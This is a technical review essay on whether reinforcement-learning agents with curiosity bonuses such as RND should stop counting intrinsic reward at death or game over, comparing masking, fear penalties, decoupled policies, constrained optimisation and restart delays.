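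Zheng and colleagues compared reward networks trained for lifetime return with others trained for episode return. The lifetime objective did better in this world, in a version where A and C swap values every 250 episodes, and in one where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a box. In each, an episode that ends badly can raise returns in later episodes, but an episodic objective penalises it. They mention no advantage for the lifetime objective in their fourth world, where the agent searches for a hidden goal, presumably because finding the goal already earns reward within the episode. Hiding the lifetime history from the reward network also hurt performance.

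These results support counting what an agent learns across episodes, but they only weakly support removing the mask from curiosity. The return that crossed episodes was the task reward used to train the reward network. The agent maximised an episodic intrinsic return, with its bonuses cut off at the end of each episode. It still explored across episodes, because the reward network's bonuses depended on earlier episodes and could reward trying C after A. So a masked agent can explore systematically over many episodes if its bonus is sophisticated enough. RND's bonus also depends on earlier episodes, but only through how familiar each screen has become.

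### What the policy carries into the next game

Alice remembers the ledge when she starts again, but RND's standard policy takes only the last four frames as input and has no record of earlier games. Anything it learns in one game carries over to the next through changes to its weights. Each batch of training data mixes 128 steps from each of 128 copies of the game, or 16,384 steps, so one instructive death is a very small part of the batch.

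The policy does benefit, though slowly. Bonuses for reaching a room train it to reach that room, and it keeps that skill in the next game. But its input doesn't show what remains to be found. The opening screen looks the same before and after the agent has explored the secret room, so the intrinsic value head assigns the same value to restarting until further training lowers the estimate.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, tested how much performance suffers when an agent cannot see what determines its bonus. A count-based bonus depends on visit counts that the agent normally cannot see, so its rewards change for no reason it can observe. They added the counts to the agent's input and left the bonus unchanged. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three kinds of agent came close to optimal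 only when they could see the counts. One of the three had a recurrent policy, which keeps a running memory of its inputs and could in principle have learned to count visits. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues dealt with the same problem by feeding the previous bonus into a recurrent agent.

Agents that remember earlier episodes can perform well. In the grid worlds of Zheng and colleagues, a recurrent policy that kept its memory throughout its lifetime outperformed agents that had to learn from scratch using the learned rewards. The language model of Jiang and colleagues reads its failed attempts and its written reflections on them before it tries again. It beat models trained on independent episodes by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. This comparison changes both the memory and the return, so the gain could come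 from either.

A return that spans episodes can also be hard to maximise. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), leading methods that train a single policy to maximise it can end up with low total reward however long they train. The paper proposes learning one policy for exploring and another for exploiting.

RND values a restart by averaging the intrinsic returns that followed restarts in recent games, whereas Alice has an idea of what she has yet to see. The argument from knowledge therefore fits the learner as a whole better than it fits the policy making the jump.

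### What a faded bonus measures

The argument also assumes that the bonuses an agent expects in later games reflect something worth learning. Lidayan and colleagues count information as valuable only if it helps the agent earn more reward. Exploring an empty wing of a maze is valuable because it narrows the search, while watching hours of random television may be worth nothing, even though it adds to the agent's history. A novelty bonus does not depend on whether a discovery will turn out to be useful.

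Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that the mismatch can be severe. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. With a count-based bonus and a horizon of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection because the varied display earns more bonus. A reward for information gained about the machine favours inspection at every discount factor below 1. They did not analyse RND, and a display with so few possible readings would probably stop rewarding an RND agent fairly soon.

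Another example from Viteri and colleagues unexpectedly gives some support to Burda and colleagues. The first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other permanently inaccessible, so no policy can be sure of learning both. If a game over restarted the machine with the same bits, the choice would no longer be permanent, and the agent could read one bit in each game. During the first game, a masked agent would give the second bit no weight, whereas an unmasked agent could count it, provided that its bonus rewarded reading the bit.

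A bonus can also fade before the agent has finished exploring a place. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a failure called detachment, in which the agent uses up the bonuses along a route to the edge of the explored area, then loses track of that edge. It has to relearn the route without bonuses, because the predictor's error on the rooms along it stays low even though the policy can no longer get through them. Alice loses little time by replaying the game only because she knows the way back.

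When the agent can no longer get back to anything interesting, the unmasked return adjusts after a delay. The restart value falls, so the agent loses more intrinsic return by dying.

### Beyond simulated environments

Burda and colleagues call the non-episodic return a natural way to explore "in simulated environments", but do not explain the restriction. The obvious reason is that a simulator can be reset for free, as often as the experimenter likes, and usually brings back the same world. The argument applies almost unchanged to a laboratory robot that drops a block and gets another one. If the robot falls down a stairwell and breaks beyond repair, there is no next episode, and the correct value for its future intrinsic return is zero. A costly repair falls between these cases, and neither convention accounts for the cost unless the designer adds it as a penalty.

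The argument doesn't apply to some simulators either. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their bonus in a game that generates a new random maze for every episode and ends the episode if the agent steps into a wall. General skill at mazes carries over to the next episode, but a map of the old maze is useless. The next maze also has many new bonuses, so an unmasked agent that had already walked most of the current one would have a good reason to end the episode by stepping into a wall.

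## The case for ending curiosity value at death

The case for masking the intrinsic return draws on work about agents that try to keep their options open, idealised agents that can die, and exploration algorithms with proven guarantees. Nobody has combined these into a single argument. None of this work was written to settle how RND should treat a game over, so applying it to curiosity bonuses takes some interpretation.

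### When there is no next episode

The argument for counting later bonuses assumes that there will be a next episode. An animal that starves to death does not get one.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, build a theory of behaviour for agents of this kind. Under their maximum occupancy principle (MOP), an agent has no external goal. It tries to keep taking varied actions and reaching varied states for as long as it can, and it seeks food only because it cannot move without energy. Its return is

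R = −Σ γᵗ ln( π(aₜ|sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β )

Here π is the probability that the agent picks an action, p is the probability of the state that follows, and α and β are weights. Unlikely actions and unlikely transitions both add to the return. Averaging over everything the agent might do gives the value of a state:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is zero when there is only one possibility and ln n when there are n equally likely ones.

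A dead agent has one action, which is to stay dead, and one possible next state. Both entropies are therefore zero at every later step, so the value of being dead is zero without a separate penalty. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, a living agent that can always choose freely among nine equally good moves gains ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, so its state is worth about 220.

The agent also favors actions that lead to states with more future value. With the same weights and predictable moves, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(γV(s′)). If one action leads to a state worth 5 and another to death, worth 0, the agent is about 140 times as likely to take the first. This ratio shrinks as the value of the surviving state falls, so an agent with less future value takes less care to avoid death.

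Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with a small food source in a corner of each. The MOP agent had nine moves, including standing still. It lost a unit of energy per step, regained a fixed amount at a food source, and could not move once its energy reached zero. They compared it with a random walker and an agent that maximised discounted food but sometimes acted at random. They set the amount of randomness so that the food-seeking agent survived as long as the MOP agent.

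The MOP agent entered all four rooms in episodes of 50,000 steps, with 10 units of energy per visit to food and a maximum reserve of 100. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before it visited much of the grid. The MOP agent visited every location over a wide range of food gains, except when the gain was small. When its energy was low, it stopped wandering and went almost straight to food.

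The MOP and food-seeking agents had matched lifespans, so the comparison between them concerns only coverage. The random walker shows why survival matters for exploring everything when death is final. However, no agent could restart after dying and continue exploring, so the experiment did not compare masked and unmasked returns.

MOP also differs from curiosity in that it values a state for the futures it leaves open, "regardless of experience", whereas a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. To a MOP agent, a room with nine free directions is worth as much on the thousandth visit as on the first. If death sent the agent back to the start with full energy, and rewards after the restart still counted toward its return, the restart would be worth about as much as any other comfortable state. The agent would then lose almost nothing by dying, and a starving agent would gain.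 RND's bonuses fade as states become familiar, so an unmasked RND agent near unexplored rooms still has a reason to stay alive. MOP therefore depends on the zero at death much more than RND does.

The difference also limits what MOP's coverage results imply about curiosity. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents in many generated environments. Each agent sought one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, information gain and MOP. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every state and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. The ranking depended heavily on the environment and the measure of success.

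An agent that avoids death does not necessarily explore. In another grid world, a cat chased the agent around an obstacle while the agent tried to reach food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared a MOP agent with one that received a reward of 1 for every step it was alive, again with matched lifespans. The survival-rewarded agent settled into a routine in which up to 90% of its loops were clockwise, while the MOP agent looped in both directions about equally. Similarly, a masked RND agent's leftover bonus on familiar screens rewards it for staying alive but not for going anywhere new.

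*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends MOP to agents that cannot see everything relevant to their survival. The agent lives on a grid with two food sources in opposite corners. Each source may be empty, and the agent can check it only by standing on it. Elsewhere, the agent relies on a belief, which is the probability it assigns to each source holding food. The value of a state depends on the agent's position, energy and belief, but is fixed at zero when energy is zero, whatever the agent believes.

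The MOP agent explored widely when its energy was above about 15 out of 30 and sought food when it was lower. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek both preferred outcomes and informative observations. At a setting where the two had comparable lifespans and similarly random policies, the MOP agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times. An agent that assigns no value to anything after death can therefore still explore widely, at least in a small world whose rules it knows.

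### The reward for being dead

Martin and colleagues showed that cutting off a return at death amounts to a reward of zero at every later step. Their proof starts from an environment in which the probabilities of all possible next observations can sum to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. If the probabilities sum to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of observing nothing further.

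They then construct a second environment in which the missing 3% goes to a death observation, which carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Histories without this observation have the same probabilities and rewards as before, and every step after death adds zero. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so an agent that maximises value will behave the same way in both.

Their results about avoiding and seeking death follow because certain immediate death is worth 0, which is less than a life of positive rewards and more than a life of negative ones. Shifting all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore changes immediate death from the worst outcome to the best for a mortal agent, though the same shift would not alter the choices of an agent that could never die. These theorems cover only certain death, and an agent with non-negative rewards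 may still take a gamble that will probably kill it.

How the program rescales a curious agent's bonuses therefore matters. Burda and colleagues divide RND's bonuses by a running standard deviation without subtracting a mean, so every bonus stays at zero or above. Many programs also subtract the mean when they standardise data, which would make every below-average bonus negative.

Suppose bonuses average 0.5 over recent play, the divisor is also 0.5, and familiar rooms give a bonus of 0.3. Division alone turns 0.3 into 0.6, so an agent that stays in familiar rooms forever has an intrinsic return of 60 at γ_I = 0.99. Subtracting the mean first turns 0.3 into −0.4, and the return becomes −40. Under the mask, the return after death is 0 in both cases. The agent therefore has a strong reason to stay alive under division alone, but if the mean is also subtracted, it would gain by dying unless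 it could reach something new soon enough.

Without the mask, subtracting the mean lowers the value of every state by 100, including the restart value, so it does not affect the choice between living and dying. *Reward Centering* (2024) makes the general point that subtracting a constant from all rewards may change an episodic problem but does not change a continuing one. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* normalises the RND bonus with a running mean and standard deviation, and its learning target has no termination mask. Copying that normalisation into a masked agent could accidentally create an incentive to die.

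MOP has a similar weakness. A common variant of its objective measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, rather than their entropy. If the default is to choose uniformly at random, this subtracts ln n from the entropy of a state with n actions. A living agent with nine equally likely moves then gets ln 9 − ln 9 = 0 per step, the same as a dead one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective is a random walk, whether or not some states kill the agent.

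Researchers in imitation learning have tried to remove such biases. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues instead replace the implicit zero with a learned reward for the state after the end:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_a, ·), summed from t = T + 1 onwards

The agent enters an absorbing state, s_a, when the episode ends. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes how learning a reward for s_a removes both the bias towards avoiding the end and the bias towards reaching it. That reward is learned by comparing the agent with an expert, though, and a curious agent usually has no expert. Its designer has to choose the value of death, and zero is the safe choice if bonuses are never negative and the fatal step gives no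 bonus.

A zero value for death protects an agent only if the agent knows what can kill it. Martin and colleagues also study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with every computable environment as a possibility and updates its beliefs from experience. It can never observe its own death, so each dangerous step it survives makes a safe world look more likely. If one hypothesis gives a 1% chance of death per step and another is identical but safe, surviving 100 steps cuts the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one to about 37% of their initial value. AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it is taking falls towards zero, whatever the true chance. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

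A game-playing agent does not have this problem, because it dies thousands of times and learns from each death. A designer therefore has a reason to use the mask even in a simulator, if the agent will later act somewhere that death is final. The agent can die repeatedly in the simulator and, with the mask, learn to value its life as if it had only one.

### A bonus for what this episode might be worth

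A designer can also interpret a curiosity bonus as a correction to an uncertain estimate of the score. An agent that has tried a door only twice knows little about what lies behind it, so the bonus raises the door's estimated value in case the true value is higher. If the score stops counting when the episode ends, there is no uncertainty about it after that point for a bonus to correct.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm of this type, called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). Every episode lasts H steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the algorithm uses its records of all earlier episodes to estimate where each action leads. It then works backwards from the end, starting with a value of zero after step H:

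Q_h(x, a) = the smallest of: the previous estimate, H, and R(x, a) + (expected V_{h+1}) + b(x, a)

where x is a state, a is an action, R is the reward and V_{h+1} is the value of the best action at the next step. An action that the agent has never tried in that state gets the highest possible value, H. For the others, the simpler version of the bonus is

b(x, a) = 7HL / √N(x, a)

where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and L is a logarithmic factor. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest Q.

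The visit counts last for all of training, but the return sums bonuses only to the end of the episode. This combination is in the lower left corner of the earlier table, along with the masked version of RND that Burda and colleagues tested.

Azar and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, the total expected reward that the agent loses by not following the best policy from the first episode. They set the bonuses large enough that, with high probability, the agent's estimates are never below the true optimal values. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) uses this property to bound the regret. Because the estimates are at least as high as the optimal values, the agent's loss in an episode cannot exceed the amount by which it overestimated its plan's value. That overestimate comes from bonuses and estimation errors along the route the agent takes. Both shrink as it gathers data, so following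 a plan that earns less than estimated helps correct the overestimate.

With the simpler bonus, regret grows roughly as H√(SAT), where S here is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. A more refined bonus, based on how much the value of the next state varies, reduces this to about √(HSAT). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the refined version matches the best achievable rate up to logarithmic factors. Since regret grows with the square root of T, running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode to about a tenth. An agent can therefore explore efficiently over many episodes without counting a bonus from the next episode, as long as it remembers what it has learned.

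This also weakens the worry that a masked Alice would be too timid. Suppose each episode has 10 steps, safe play is known to be worth 4, and an untested jump is always fatal. The agent knows that a fall is worth nothing, but not that the jump will fail. Let the bonus be 8/√N. The agent values the jump at 10 before the first attempt, then at 8.0, 5.7, 4.6 and 4.0 after one, two, three and four deaths. It therefore dies four times before it stops preferring the jump to safe play, even though nothing after death counts.

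The UCBVI agent takes these risks because UCBVI attaches the bonus to the action, so the agent counts the bonus for an uncertain jump however the jump turns out. RND gives its bonus for the screen that follows, so a failed jump earns at most the bonus for a death scene. Some of the risk aversion that Burda and colleagues attribute to the episodic return may therefore come from rewarding the resulting screen instead of the attempt.

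However, UCBVI's episodes end after a fixed number of steps, H, rather than when the agent fails. If death were a state in which nothing happened until step H, UCBVI would at first assign an optimistic value to that state too, and would have to learn that it was worth nothing. The masked agent in the example doesn't have to learn this because its designer set the value of death to zero.

### Optimism and information

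Optimism does not cover everything an agent might want to learn. Azar and colleagues describe the ideal solution as planning over the agent's beliefs as well as its physical state, which is intractable even for small problems. An agent that planned this way would value information for its use at any later time, including in later episodes. If novelty bonuses represent that value, as Lidayan and colleagues suggest, the intrinsic return should continue past a game over, because the agent keeps the information it has gained.

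In many problems, episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns lead to similar behaviour. In the three-object grid world of Zheng and colleagues, an optimistic agent tries object A first because it might be worth 1, then moves on to C if A turns out to be worth too little. The agent does not need to consider later episodes to do this.

An optimistic agent and an agent that values information across episodes act differently when information is useful only in later episodes. Suppose one of 100 boxes contains a prize, and it is the same box in every episode. The agent can open one box or read a label that names the right one, and either choice ends the episode. An optimistic agent that knows the label gives no reward will never read it, because reading cannot raise the score in that episode. It opens boxes one at a time and needs about 50 episodes, on average, to find the prize. An agent that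 values information across episodes reads the label in the first episode and takes the prize in every later one.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, bring RND itself under the optimistic reading. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, starts with a fixed random function g and trains a second function c to cancel it on the states and actions the agent has experienced. Wherever the agent has little data, the cancellation is poor, so what remains serves as a measure of novelty:

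novelty(s, a) = |g(s, a) + c(s, a)|

A separate network predicts discounted future novelty. The exploring policy maximises the estimated task value plus β times the sum of present and future novelty, averaged over several random functions. A second policy maximises the task value alone. The task-value network bootstraps from this second policy so that exploration does not distort its estimates.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe RND, which has the same basic components, as a simple case of optimistic value learning. Burda and colleagues had already related RND's prediction error to uncertainty in predicting a function that is zero everywhere. An agent can be very unfamiliar with a screen that has no bearing on its score, so the RND bonus is a stand-in for uncertainty about points, and it lacks UCBVI's guarantee that the estimates stay above the true values.

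DEVOTE does not settle how to treat death. Its published pseudocode has no termination mask on either stream:

task target = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

novelty target = γ × (novelty(s′, a′) + future novelty(s′, a′))

DEVOTE treats the two streams alike, as the optimistic reading requires, but it does so by letting both continue. Its experiments also do not test fatal endings. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to get around a wall, an episode ends early when the robot reaches the goal but not when it falls over. A task in which a robot arm lifts and places a cube also ends early only on success. DEVOTE achieved higher returns than RND and the other baselines on both tasks, which supports its way of estimating novelty but is not evidence for or against masking novelty.

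The optimistic argument is strongest for an agent whose designer cares about the score in each episode. If the bonus continued past death while the points stopped, the combined value would still be optimistic, because bonuses are never negative, but it would include bonuses unrelated to the current score. The agent might then give up points it was sure of to collect those bonuses. The argument does not apply to an agent trained on curiosity alone, since there is no task return to be optimistic about.

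### Where the episode ends

An agent's caution therefore depends on where its designer ends the episode, which may have little to do with danger. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues balanced a pole on a moving cart and treated the agent as dead if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached a border. They treated their four-legged robot as dead if its body touched the ground or rose too high. The cart and pole could physically keep moving after the pole reached 37 degrees, but the agent avoids that angle because its designer made the state absorbing.

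In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) makes a related criticism of MOP, arguing that its apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on a "survival instinct" built into how the model divides the world into actions and states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that MOP's drive to survive comes implicitly from how it treats terminal states. For the active inference agent, they had to choose a terminal value directly, and they note that this choice determines how the agent balances exploration and caution.

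The objection is weaker where the boundary matches a real loss. An agent with no energy cannot move, so its future entropy would be zero even if the program let the episode continue. Whether a tilted pole is a real loss depends on whether the cart could swing it back up. After a game over in Montezuma's Revenge, the program continues with a new game, so only the optimistic argument still supports a value of zero. A defender of the mask can reply that the designer already stops counting points at game over, and that if this is right for the score, it is also right for uncertainty about the score.

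That reply justifies where the bonus stops, but not how cautious the agent becomes, which still depends on the predictor's leftover error. The mask also applies when an episode ends in success. If AntMaze masked its novelty bonuses when the robot reached the goal, the robot would lose all its future bonuses by arriving, just as it would in a fatal fall. The reward of 2,500 for arriving would probably outweigh that loss, but if the reward were small enough, the robot would do better to keep wandering round the maze.

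## The case for putting caution somewhere other than the episode boundary

Cutting off intrinsic returns at the end of each episode makes the agent cautious about whatever happens to end an episode. The alternative is to let expected bonuses continue past a game over and discourage dying in some other way. Researchers have developed components for this, mostly for other purposes. They include separate value estimates for points, learned fear, a second policy for exploration, and restarts that take time or reduce reward.

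Cutting off a return does not reliably produce caution. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that must stop once a budget runs out. The prospect of losing future rewards makes such an agent careful, but it also becomes reckless because it can't lose more than its remaining budget. In one example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give, and its budget, the user's satisfaction, is 10. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20, averaging 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100, averaging 4.5. Because the assistant can lose at most 10, it values the answers at 8 and 9 respectively and picks the detailed one.

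RND's bonus is never negative, so an RND agent whose intrinsic return stops at death has no future penalties to avoid by dying. If a designer adds penalties to that return, the agent can avoid later ones by ending the episode early.

### Points as a reason to stay alive

In the two-head design, an agent with unmasked curiosity still loses its expected points at game over, which already gives it a reason to be cautious. Burda and colleagues found that masking curiosity made less difference to exploration when their agents also earned points, and they suggest that the extrinsic reward helped to "preserve useful behaviors".

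The protection is only as large as the points the agent expects. Take the ledge again, with S = 4, G = 10, γ_I = 0.99 and a walk of 10 steps back from the start, so that a failed jump is worth N = 3.62. Suppose the agent will score one point t steps from now if it is alive, on whichever side of the gap. With E = 0.999^t and the usual coefficient of 2, the agent should jump when

p > (S + 2E − N) / (G + 2E − N)

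| Next point | Value of the point (2E) | Lowest chance worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 100 steps | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| In 1,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| In 3,000 steps | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Never | 0 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the extrinsic head has practically no effect on the agent's behavior. This happens early in training, before the agent has learned to score, and again late in a game, when it has already collected every point it knows how to get. Burda and colleagues noticed that in the late-game case their agent often kept playing with dangerous objects, although they suspect that this was partly because such situations were rare.

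The same applies to the agent in the explored dead end, which valued dying and restarting at 4.4 and walking out at 1.1. It chooses to walk out only if it expects an extrinsic return above about 1.65, and otherwise it chooses to die.

The coefficient of 2 that weights points against bonuses also sets how heavily death is penalized, so critics who object to the designer's hidden judgement about death in the mask face the same objection if they rely on the coefficient. But the designer has to choose some weighting anyway, and once it is set, the penalty for each death depends on the points the agent forfeits. This reply is weaker when rewards are clipped, because the agent then has no more reason to protect a valuable treasure than a key.

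### Learned fear

Where there are no points, a designer can make an agent cautious by penalising danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) did this with a second network that learned to recognise states shortly before a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. On Adventure Seeker, a toy game in which the agent has only a few steps to escape, every agent with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs.

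The method depends on two numbers set by hand. The fear radius is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous, and the fear factor scales the penalty. The radius was 5 for Adventure Seeker and 20 for the cart-pole task. The factor was 40 for Adventure Seeker and 0.5 for three Atari games. The danger network also learns from catastrophes, so the agent must experience some before the penalty can help it avoid them.

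Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead supply the examples in advance. Their danger detector is a neural network with an external memory. Before the agent starts learning, the detector trains on 38 three-step sequences that approach a fatal ending and 38 that do not. During play, it encodes the agent's last three frames and compares the result with its memory contents. It outputs the probability that the agent is repeating one of the dangerous approaches, which the program converts into a negative reward and adds to the task reward.

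An earlier method by some of the same researchers evaluated single images, so it penalised an agent for being near a danger even if the agent wasn't moving towards it. A self-driving car trained this way might avoid other traffic altogether.

The test environment was Miniworld Sidewalk, a 3D simulation in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. It has to walk along a pavement to a goal, and stepping into the street ends the episode without any penalty. Episodes last at most 150 steps. Sanchez and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 1,000 episodes and averaged five runs. They varied a setting called β, which the text describes as the danger probability needed to trigger the penalty. (In the pseudocode, β multiplies the probability instead.)

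| Agent | Mean episode length | Mean fear reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 |
| Fear of sequences, β = 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 |
| Fear of sequences, β = 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 |
| Fear of sequences, β = 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 |

Fear of sequences lengthened episodes by about 12% at the low setting and 18% at the middle one, and slightly shortened them at the high one. Agents almost never reached the goal, so longer episodes mostly mean that they died later, and an agent that stood still would also have survived. The average task reward was never above 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from a known optimal policy, so the paper's claim that its agent can solve such environments is much too strong.

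Fear of single images nearly halved the agent's survival time. The detector always gave at least a small penalty, so each extra step added to the total, and dying stopped the penalties. Martin and colleagues' theorem about negative rewards predicts this result. It also suggests that a designer should let the fear penalties continue past death, so that the agent cannot escape a constant penalty by dying.

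None of these agents had a curiosity bonus, so the experiment does not show whether fear can restrain an unmasked curious agent. Fear and curiosity might work well together, because Sanchez and colleagues partly blame PPO's poor exploration for the agents' failure to find the goal.

One difficulty is that a detector that recognises dangerous approaches also penalises the ones that succeed. If the run-up to the ledge costs f in fear, whatever the outcome, the agent should jump when

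p > (S − N + f) / (G − N)

With γ_I = 0.99 and a walk of 100 steps, the threshold without fear is 0.30. A fear cost of f = 1 raises it to 0.41, while a penalty of 1 for each game over raises it to 0.37. Once f exceeds 6, the agent refuses even a jump that is certain to succeed. A penalty applied only at death never makes the agent refuse such a jump.

The method again relies on the designer's judgement to choose the example sequences and β. Sanchez and colleagues warn that a badly set threshold could cause unexpected risk-taking, and they advise against using the method in critical infrastructure. One reply is to calculate how bad failure is from facts about the task.

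Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, do this for a driving agent. When the agent commits a safety violation, its learning target is a large negative number, −c*, in place of the zero that a mask would give. To choose c*, they assume that once a car is in serious trouble, a violation follows within H steps. They then compare the best possible run that ends in a violation with the worst possible run that stays safe. If the penalty repeats at every step after the violation, and leaving out a further term for fear, the safe run wins when

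c* > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, c* has to exceed about 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. The designer has to estimate how soon trouble leads to a crash, but not how heavily to penalize a crash. The formula guarantees only that certain failure is worse than certain safety, so the agent may still risk failure when it isn't certain.

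Hu and colleagues also use curiosity, in their case to make a car more careful in unfamiliar situations. Their agent predicts the next state, and a large error means that the situation is unfamiliar. The error lowers the amount of predicted danger that the agent will tolerate before it hands control to an expert, which may be a person or another program. The agent gets no reward for the error. In simulated and real-world tests, the method reduced safety violations while keeping task performance close to that of strong baselines.

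Caution might also come from a second positive drive. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), which simulated agents in grid worlds with fatal dangers, suggests balancing curiosity with a drive to gain control over the environment.

### One policy to explore and another to use

A designer may not mind an agent that dies often in training, as long as the finished agent does not. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train two policies, a method they call decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL). The exploration policy plays the game and learns from points plus bonuses, while the exploitation policy learns from the same experience with only the points as reward. DEVOTE makes a similar separation.

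The exploitation policy has to learn from actions chosen by the exploration policy. One version of DeRL corrects for this by weighting each action by its probability under the exploitation policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. If the exploitation policy would take a safe path with probability 0.6 and the exploration policy with probability 0.2, each example of the safe path counts three times. These weights become unstable when the two policies become very different.

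Schäfer and colleagues tested DeRL in two small environments where the agent must find a distant reward. In some of the harder tasks, DeRL reached high returns with up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary curious agent. It was also less sensitive to the size of the bonus, although one version did badly throughout the second environment. In an extra test, the exploration policy learned from bonuses alone. The exploitation policy still solved the easier task, even though the exploration policy never scored well. In the harder task, the difference between the two policies hurt the exploitation policy's performance.

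Every episode in these tests had a fixed length and the agent could not die, so DeRL's effect on caution has to be inferred from its design. DeRL does not make the explorer any more cautious about dying, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on a robot. The exploitation policy can learn from the explorer's deaths without being rewarded for novelty itself. However, it learns only from points, so it won't learn to avoid a death that doesn't lose any.

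A designer could fill this gap by penalising death only in the exploitation policy's rewards. The designer would again have to set the size of the penalty by hand, but it would no longer discourage exploration, and the designer could change it later and retrain on stored experience. Schäfer and colleagues also tried penalising differences between the two policies, which made returns steadier. If the exploration policy is reckless, though, that penalty may make the exploitation policy more reckless too, or limit exploration.

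Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, constrain curiosity instead. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), requires the curious policy to earn as many points as the best policy that cares only about points. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so the program trains a points-only policy alongside the curious one and compares them. The curious policy maximises

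(1 + α) × points + bonuses

and the multiplier α adjusts itself:

α ← α − step size × (points of the curious policy − points of the points-only policy)

When the curious policy falls behind, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives points more weight. The two policies take turns collecting experience, so the curious policy still controls the agent for part of training.

On 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.65 that EIPO with the RND bonus would outscore an agent trained on points alone. The probability for ordinary RND was 0.49. They also tested a decoupled agent adapted from DeRL. On the games where RND beats the points-only agent, the decoupled agent's mean normalised score was 1.5, against 436 for EIPO. EIPO's confidence interval was very wide, at about 109 to 875, but even its lower end was far above the decoupled agent's score.

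EIPO is the best answer to the complaint that these numbers are set by hand, because the designer asks for no loss of score and the program finds the weight, α. For the ledge with a 10-step walk back and an expected extrinsic return of 1, the threshold is 0.24 when α is 0.5 and 0.47 when α is 4. But if the agent expects no points, the threshold is 0.06 whatever α is. In a simple navigation task, α fell until the agent began to find the reward and rose only afterwards, so this caution arrives late. Chen and colleagues did not count deaths. Their curious policy also has a single value estimate for points and bonuses combined, and a designer would have to split it before masking only the points.

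### Making failure cost time

When Alice gets a game over, she loses the time it takes to replay the opening. A designer can lengthen this delay for an agent by making it wait before each new game. With γ_I = 0.99 and a 10-step walk back to the ledge, a 100-step wait without bonuses raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.31. The agent in the dead end is 140 steps farther from the unexplored branch than the start is, so any wait longer than 140 steps removes its reason to die.

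*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* shows what happens when failure loses the agent almost no time. The study removes scheduled resets from simulated robot tasks, but a robot that falls still returns to its starting pose. The program records the fall as an ordinary step, so the agent bootstraps from the estimated value of the state after the restart. The study uses task reward instead of curiosity bonuses.

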